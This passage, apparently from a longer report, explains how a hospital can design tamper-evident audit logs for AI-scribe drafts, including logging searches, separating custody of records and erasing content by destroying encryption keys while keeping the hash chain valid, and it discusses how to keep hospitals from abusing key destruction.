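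Every search of the log should itself be logged, along with who searched, what they looked for and why. Someone could then find out, for example, that a manager had looked up one consultant 40 times in the month before a pay dispute. These entries should not copy the content viewed, or the access log would become another store of medical data that needs the same protection.

Separate custody doesn't delete anything, so in principle an investigator can still establish everything the full log would show, but they need several people to cooperate, which takes time. If the hospital controls all the custodians, it can also delay or refuse an inconvenient request. An outside investigator therefore needs a right of access in a law or contract, with a deadline. For urgent cases, such as a fault that could be affecting other patients that day, the hospital could allow immediate access and review the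 reason afterwards.

### Erasing the content but keeping the chain

In a hash chain, deleting an old entry breaks the fingerprints that follow it. A hospital that has to erase a patient's data could therefore make its log look tampered with. It can avoid the problem by encrypting the content and later destroying the key:

1. The software creates a random key for each draft and encrypts the draft with it.
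2. It writes the encrypted text to the log and calculates the entry's fingerprint from that text.
3. A separate system stores the key.
4. When the retention period ends, the custodian destroys the key, and the software adds an entry recording who did this, when and under which rule.
5. An investigator who checks the log later recalculates the fingerprints from the encrypted text. It has not changed, so the chain is still valid.

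With a modern cipher and a 256-bit key, nobody can recover the draft by trying keys. The hospital can also erase one patient's drafts without affecting anyone else's. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts each event's details separately, so it could support this.

Destroying the encryption key makes the content unreadable only if every copy of the key is destroyed, including those in backups. A draft exported to a spreadsheet remains readable. So does anything outside the encrypted part of the entry, such as a patient's name in the title, so the unencrypted part should use codes instead of names. If the log also contains a keyed fingerprint of the draft, the custodian has to destroy that key too. Otherwise, someone who has it could still check guesses at a short draft against the fingerprint.

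After the key is destroyed, the investigator can still show that a draft of a certain length existed, that the consultant's account opened it at 16:50:00 and signed it three seconds later, and that nobody has altered those entries since. That is strong evidence that the consultant did not read a 400-word letter in those three seconds. But the investigator can no longer tell whether the scribe made the mistake.

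This method also lets a dishonest hospital destroy evidence by erasing the key to one damaging draft, and the chain would still pass every test. The main protection is the entry recording the destruction. An investigator can compare it with the retention schedule and ask why this key was destroyed in March when the others from that week were kept until September. A hospital that holds all the keys could still destroy one without recording it, though the missing key would then be unexplained. An outside custodian could prevent this by destroying keys only on the agreed dates or after a documented request, and by halting all destruction as soon as a patient complains or a court orders the hospital to preserve its records.
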